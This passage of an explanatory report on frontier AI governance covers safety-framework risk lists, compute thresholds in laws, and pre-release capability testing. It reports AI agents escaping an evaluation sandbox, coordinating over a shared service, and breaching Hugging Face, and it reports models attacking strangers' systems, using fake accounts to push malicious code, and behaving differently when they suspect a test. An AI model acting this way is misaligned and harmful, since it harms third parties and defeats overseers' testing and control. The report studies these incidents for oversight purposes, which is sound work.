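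Coercion came later and mostly widened the list of risks. OpenAI had chosen on its own to track biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It added manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and a broader idea of loss of control when it wrote for regulators. It has not worked out tiers for manipulation, which comes close to decoupling, though OpenAI admits that the category is unfinished.

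The evidence for plain imitation is thinner. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to develop tests for biological weapons risks, which looks copied from developers in a different situation. But Magic listed the danger only as "potentially" relevant, and a good enough coding model might know a lot of biology. Cohere is a better test because it made the same promise in Seoul as the others but published a very different list of risks. The Seoul commitments therefore did not force anyone to adopt the standard list.

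### The case that these are the gravest risks

Developers may have agreed on the same risks simply because they were right about them, and events since 2023 support this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

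Loss of control is also no longer only theoretical. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal security test, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Without being told to target Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they also compromised its systems.

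The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests rather than incidents. OpenAI judged in early 2025 that some of its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. According to a California State Senate press release, an expert working group that advised the state found that evidence for CBRN and loss-of-control risks had grown in the few months between its draft and final reports.

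Most of this evidence is newer than the list, so the people who drew it up predicted well, which isomorphism cannot explain. However, their success in predicting the listed dangers is little evidence about the ones they left off. Developers have tested hard for biological and cyber abilities, so it is not surprising that they found some. To rank these dangers against others, they would have needed to test as hard for the others.

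Listing a danger also does not guarantee that a developer will be ready for it. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity risks for years, but it underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so was not monitoring it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, drew the lesson that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

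OpenAI has also published its criteria for listing a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological weapons meet these criteria fairly easily. Discrimination in lending is measurable, but it is neither new nor sudden. A slow loss of trust in elections might be severe, but it would be hard to measure and would have no clear beginning.

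Most of these conditions make sense for deciding which dangers need a test before release, since a harm that builds up slowly leaves time to respond. Measurability, however, has nothing to do with how bad a danger is. Developers need it to set thresholds, but requiring it favors the dangers that testers already understand. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta also gives criteria for inclusion, but that neither company explains why the categories it leaves out don't meet those criteria.

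### What critics would add

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organization SaferAI, think every framework should cover manipulation as well as cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. The researchers also object that most developers give no reason for leaving out manipulation or some forms of loss of control. METR names three abilities that only some policies address: self-replication, advanced persuasion, and deceiving developers by appearing to share their goals.

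Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception rather than catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act does not address bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

Anthropic has moved in yet another direction. Its 2026 policy covers sabotage by models used inside AI companies, where they might influence how their successors are trained. It also covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, which could upset the global balance of power. California's definition would probably not include such a shift in power unless it led to a qualifying incident.

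SaferAI complains more broadly that developers hardly commit to looking for dangers beyond their lists. The researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the whole process, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. One or two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency.

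Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a harsh benchmark does not fully explain the low scores. On processes for identifying previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored zero and none scored above 10 percent. Developers did slightly better on commitments to watch for new risks after release, where Meta and Cohere scored 50 percent, but most committed to little there too.

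These figures describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Anthropic published research on open-ended testing in 2022 but earned no credit for it because the company did not promise in its framework to continue. xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised in its framework. Companies also earn credit for having a process, whether or not the process is any good.

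The scores also depend on judgment, because the line between a "partially" and a "moderately" addressed criterion is not sharp. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which rates more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding on unknown risks is more reliable than the ranking, because a zero means that the document does not mention the subject, and anyone can check that.

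SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy before the 2026 revisions. OpenAI's 2026 framework might earn a better score because it describes structured processes for identifying risks and draws on advice from academics, industry bodies, the American government and the European Commission. Outside advisers could identify a danger that OpenAI's own staff had not considered, though academics seem likelier to do so than the Commission, whose Code already names the same four risks as OpenAI's framework.

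## Why do laws use training compute as a trigger, and what does it miss?

The duty to look for catastrophic risks falls only on developers whose models count as powerful enough. Most laws decide this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total, but even specialists confuse it with a speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a careful comparison of frontier AI laws, explains FLOPs as operations "per second".

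### Counting the operations

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers have a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

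Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 that American states use. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24, which matches the figure DeepSeek reported. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU line.

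### The lines in the laws

The American entries below come from the texts of the laws. The California text is *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The New York text is the amended RAISE Act from the State Legislature, and the Illinois text is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Korean entry follows *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen, 2026).

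| Law | Training compute | Further test | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | None | Model testing, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | For all, a report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published framework and risk assessments |
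| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | The system must be state of the art and able to cause widespread, significant effects | Risk management program, incident monitoring, documents to the ministry within three months |
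| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government, including safety test results |

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to the European Parliament. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

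### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order set the American compute threshold in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on theirs that December. Neither text explains why danger should begin at its chosen power of ten. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold was low enough to cover GPT-4, while the American one was almost five times higher than that estimate and so applied mainly to models that nobody had built yet.

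The difference also affected how many companies the laws would cover. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 about $104 million, allowing for bugs and failed attempts. He wrote that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one run, but many companies, including European ones, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

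States then copied the American number. CSIS traces the high thresholds in state bills to Biden's order, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's threshold mirrors it. New York's first version combined 10^26 with a training cost above $100 million. Clark estimates that the two tests set nearly the same threshold in 2024, though a cost test exempts more models as computing gets cheaper. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final law conforms to California's definition. Illinois became the third state to use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template".

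South Korea is the clearest case of imitation. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials justify the 10^26 threshold by citing advances in technology and overseas trends "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". Ten months earlier, President Trump had revoked the federal order that introduced this number, although California had just written it into law. The ministry could equally have copied the EU's lower threshold, which appears in the same document. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government wanted the law to reach as few companies as possible. If so, the American example gave officials a respectable reason for a threshold they already preferred.

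A single definition is convenient for developers, which helps explain why the states use the same number, but not why that number should be 10^26.

### The case for compute

Regulators can use training compute to estimate roughly how capable a model is before they know anything else about it, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats compute as a proxy for capability that identifies models that need closer scrutiny. On this view, the threshold is only a first filter, and later tests establish whether a model is dangerous.

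Training compute is easy to measure because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Clark's estimate used a chip that could perform 312 trillion operations a second and ran at 60 percent of that speed. At this rate, 10^26 FLOP takes nearly 150 million chip-hours, or about ten months on 20,000 chips. Newer chips are faster, but a company still can't easily hide such a large chip purchase or the electricity the chips use. Outsiders can also estimate training compute, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.

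Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because a run that takes months on thousands of chips has to be planned. California's law can therefore cover anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A dangerous-capability evaluation cannot give the same early warning because it needs a model to test.

A compute threshold puts little burden on the developers it exempts. A university group that trains a model with a thousandth of the threshold compute can tell it is exempt without hiring a lawyer or testing for biological weapons risks. The threshold also keeps the regulator's list short. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than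 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training compute thresholds to work. Training a dangerous model must require a large, monitored cluster of chips, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. Spreading training across many small sites could undermine the first condition. The second is already weakening, because a model's abilities now depend less on the size of its training run.

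### What the count misses

Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains over the previous year on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^15 FLOP for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Its operator could let it reason a hundred times longer, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Either would take about a hundred times as much compute and might improve the answer a good deal, but the training compute would still be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

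No current threshold imposes a duty based on computing power used at run time, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with extra computing at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The danger is somewhat limited because the operator has to pay for the extra computing on every answer, which puts the strongest performance out of reach of people with little money or hardware.

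Much of a model's ability to reason at length comes from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. The three state laws count the compute used for this and other fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with little compute. DeepSeek said it cost about $294,000 to turn V3 into its 2025 reasoning model, R1, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, so a model just below a threshold would usually stay below it. Counting compute works better when developers use a lot of it for reinforcement learning, as xAI did for Grok 4 in 2025.

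A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably falls entirely outside California's law, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is even harder to capture. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains the model on a few billion tokens written by a frontier model. This may improve the model greatly but adds less than a thousandth to the compute count, which also excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

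New York's bill as first passed, published by the New York State Senate, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. An earlier Senate draft would also have required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if someone ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model. The amended law, which follows California's wording, dropped the distillation rule and has no such list of tests. The change gave companies a common definition but removed provisions aimed at gaps that California's law leaves open. This is stronger evidence that convergence has a drawback than the shared threshold is, because legislators had identified the problem and drafted a response before they conformed.

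Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given level of ability. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and did at least as well on standard tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 falls under the EU's presumption but below the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. If OpenAI has trained a larger model, it still has duties under the state laws, but they concern that model and not GPT-5. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". California's legislators conceded part of the point in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

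Specialized biological models fall outside the state laws for a different reason, which is that the laws cover only models with broad training data and general uses. A model trained purely on DNA is therefore exempt however much compute it took. Evo 2, a genome model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. By the rule of thumb, that took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times the biological threshold in Biden's order. The states copied the order's general threshold but not this one. Compute may not be the best measure for these models anyway, because much depends on what data they are trained on. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

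Finally, the laws count a model's training compute once, whether its owner runs one copy or ten thousand. A team of agents built on a model below the threshold could divide up a search for software flaws, with some examining code and others checking the findings. The gain from such teams depends on the task, so it is hard to express as one number. It should be largest for work that splits into independent parts, as searching for flaws often does.

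### Other ways to decide who is covered

The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. *Article 51* makes "high impact capabilities" the test and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has them. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

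Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model. The criteria include measures of size other than compute, such as the number of parameters and the quantity of training data, as well as test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many customers it has (Springlex, *Annex XIII*, 2024). A distilled coding model with modest training compute but excellent test results could therefore qualify. However, officials must first notice the model and gather evidence, which may happen only after its release. They also cannot designate Evo 2 this way if it does not count as a general-purpose model.

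Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. A rule that covered everything a large developer builds would include its distilled models and those it uses only internally. The revenue test in the state laws does not do this, because it applies in addition to the compute threshold and so limits the heavier duties to fewer companies. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales could train a model above 10^26 operations and have to file only the basic reports.

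The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, partly corrects this. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that crosses the compute line would have to provide transparency and incident reports, and the heavier duties would depend on spending on AI development as well as revenue. A licensed outside organization would continually assess the roughly five companies in the top tier. The bill would still not cover a small company with a dangerous small model.

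Capability thresholds, which most frontier safety frameworks already use, come closest to what lawmakers are worried about because they apply to models of any size. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed one. A law that relied on capability alone would have to make every developer run the tests, or trust developers to guess which models needed them. A compute threshold avoids this problem, which is a good reason to keep it as the first filter and add a cheap screening test for smaller models.

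Under South Korea's law, a system's abilities and possible effects count only if its training compute has reached 10^26 operations, so a smaller system that met both of those tests would be exempt. Of current laws, only the EU's lets officials include a general-purpose model that falls below the compute threshold.

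## What does testing models before release catch, and what does it miss?

A compute threshold can pick out a model for scrutiny, but someone then has to find out what the model can do, usually through a dangerous-capability evaluation. This tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers, government institutes and private evaluators run these tests, mostly in the last weeks before a release.

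### From a feared attack to a release decision

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. They cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they design a proxy task, a safe exercise that resembles the harm. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, and compare the results with a capability threshold. The developer decides whether to release the model and with what protections.

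Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in this way in November 2026. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could, by itself, find and exploit a path through a company network that specialists had designed to be secure. Zero Energy, a simulated network for practicing attacks (a cyber range), stood in for the company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted weak path.

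To elicit capabilities, the institute switched off the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but took 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In AISI's tests earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier 32-step range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

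Twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above 78 percent, because a model with that rate would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5 percent of the time. But after a perfect score, the range can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is, except by its speed and cost.

The threshold was OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach it either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mostly tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The institute judged that its results supported the Critical rating OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in mid-November. The rating did not prevent the release, because OpenAI's framework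 allows a dangerous model to be released if its safeguards are strong enough, which a test with the safeguards off cannot show.

Most overseers of frontier models now rely on testing before release. The GPAI Code's risk tiers and the frameworks that California and New York require depend on it, and the American government expanded its own testing in 2026 through CAISI's agreements with developers. The American and British governments disagreed that September about who should test new models first, but both assumed that the testing should happen before release.

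### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026 a dangerous-capability evaluation caused real damage. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead found one another through a shared software service, used it as a message board and got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

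Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had already worked out the hidden codes by other means, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check how agents got the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

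The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting such inquiries influenced some of their drafting.

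Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check that applies only before release would never have applied to it. OpenAI had also left its internal tests less protected than its products. It used monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. There were earlier signs of trouble. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a security alert on 27 June. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing.

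Other organizations had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to strangers' systems during evaluations built by one outside partner. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. In AISI's own tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

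These accidents all happen because evaluators give a model a hostile goal and remove the safeguards that would stop it, in order to learn the most it can do. If the test environment is less secure than they think, this may be the most dangerous setting the model is ever in.

### Ability and disposition

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, with little regard to what it tends to do. This used to be sensible, because if a model cannot break into a well-defended network, nobody needs to know whether it would try. After GPT-6.2 Astra's results, the developer can no longer rely on that inability for cyberattacks and needs to know when the model would attack without being asked.

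An ExploitGym score measures how many tasks the agents solved, not whether they harmed anyone in the process. After the incident, OpenAI built a separate test of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The same model might therefore be fairly safe in a product but reckless in a laboratory, so a developer cannot measure its disposition once and assume that the result holds everywhere.

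Evaluators have begun to test directly how models tend to behave. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects, without touching any real systems. A company can reasonably decide that any model able to help build a weapon needs strong protection, but nobody has a good basis for choosing an acceptable rate of unprovoked attacks, or for converting 29.2 percent of staged scenarios into a rate for ordinary use.

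### How well the exercise stands for the harm

Zero Energy probably overstated the danger in some ways. It had no active defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had planned. AISI has said that its ranges lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra at work, although a company without one might not have noticed.

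How much more dangerous a new model looks than an older one depends on the exercise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a less abrupt change between two OpenAI models, on challenges that involve real software and hardware, than another evaluator found with Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did when a run finished, which looks like a leap from harmless to dangerous. In Irregular's tests, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for an AI.

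A test can also understate the danger. ExploitGym was meant to measure what each agent could do alone, but Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and reached milestones that none could have reached separately. The benchmark's flaws contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

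### Models that recognize a test

Testing also relies on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. Newer models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

AISI later replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or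 greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

A lower rate of attacks in testing may not mean that a model is safer. Suppose a model attacks in 30 percent of runs when it treats the setting as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of runs, evaluators will measure 15 percent. If its successor suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, they will measure 3 percent, even though its behavior outside testing is the same. Evaluators can separately examine the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but it might suspect one without writing that down.

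Anthropic's four incidents involved the opposite mistake. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that has learned that harmful-looking tasks are usually exercises may carry out a real one.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, also questions published safety scores. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks.

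### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

Anthropic's August report argued that, as of 15 July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

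Their review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates AI research, have had similarly mixed results. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, though later evidence supported the company's conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

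In all three reviews, METR found the conclusion more convincing than the company's case for it. The October finding is the most worrying for the method as a whole, because the argument that a model is safe due to its limited ability stops holding as models improve. If the tests would not detect a higher risk, the developer might not notice when the argument no longer holds.

### What testing has achieved

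Testing has nonetheless found real weaknesses in time for people to act. In August, after preliminary evaluations, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming Astra model, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls before release. The Zero Energy results gave the National Cyber Security Centre reason to tell organizations to reassess their defenses immediately. Tests also showed that Mythos 5 was ready to deceive a stranger, which a list of its abilities would not have shown. Testing models with their safeguards switched off is useful too, since somebody may one day get around the safeguards or steal the model.

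Developers are also extending their checks beyond the weeks before release. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic's report describes a review before the company uses a model internally, and California's SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases of misbehavior and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

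Outsiders are getting some view of models that the public never uses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had extensive access to Anthropic for a later study. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, to avoid helping rival developers, is understandable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it.

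Evidence gathered after release also helps. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and based part of its confidence on weeks of public use without major incidents. Such evidence is useful for harms that show up quickly, but it arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using the kinds of behavior that the incident had revealed. The monitors should be good at recognizing another attack like the one in July, but it is harder to know how well they would detect something OpenAI has not seen yet.

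## What happens when evaluators share software and organisations?

Testing a model requires software that gives it tasks and tools, records what it does and grades the result. Many evaluators once wrote their own. A growing number now use one free program from the British institute, and some evaluators work for several overseers at once. This saves a lot of effort, but a single mistake can now affect the results of evaluators who seem independent of each other.

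### Inspect and its users

The British institute released the program, called Inspect, in May 2024. An evaluator chooses the tasks, decides how the model will attempt them, and picks a scorer to mark the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and logs each step. The software around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the number of tries it gets, is called the scaffold or harness. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main program.

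Apollo Research, a British group known for testing whether models deceive people, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and published its reasons in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. It expected Inspect to provide features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes, where agents can run code in isolation. It had also found it painful to rewrite its tests whenever a partner used different software. The drawbacks it listed were less control over design, a poorer fit with its own needs, slower new features and weeks of work to move old tests, but it did not mention the risk of errors shared by evaluators that use the same software.

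METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of Inspect, and one of its engineers calls the program "absolutely central" to its work. CAISI also runs its evaluations on Inspect. Arcadia Impact, which maintains the library under contract to the British institute, names the think tank RAND as another user.

Evaluators are converging on shared software, but little of this looks like institutional isomorphism. Apollo tried Inspect before adopting it, as an organization does when it is learning rather than copying. Inspect also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they can exchange tests, and Apollo said it hoped others would follow. Still, a flaw in shared software affects everyone who uses it, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

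### One evaluator, several overseers

Developers and oversight bodies also work with some of the same evaluators. Besides its work with five leading developers, the British institute and the EU AI Office, METR belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. The developers have given METR free access to their models.

So many bodies rely on METR for good reasons. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and METR has learned from working with companies that do not show one another their methods. A rival group would probably need years to catch up. But if METR's staff had a mistaken idea about how agents fail, that idea could influence the developers' tests and the advice their supervisors receive.

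Governments also pool their testing. In 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In an assessment by CAISI, the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Because the two governments did part of the work together, their agreement about Kimi K3 is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

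### How much the scaffold changes the score

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the scaffold changed but the model stayed the same. On SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents repair real software, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models using the standardized scaffold.

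The largest differences come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine tests. On a software test of 50 tasks, GPT-5 solved 46 percent with a scaffold designed for repairing code and 12 percent with a general-purpose one. For o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but chance alone would not produce a gap of that size.

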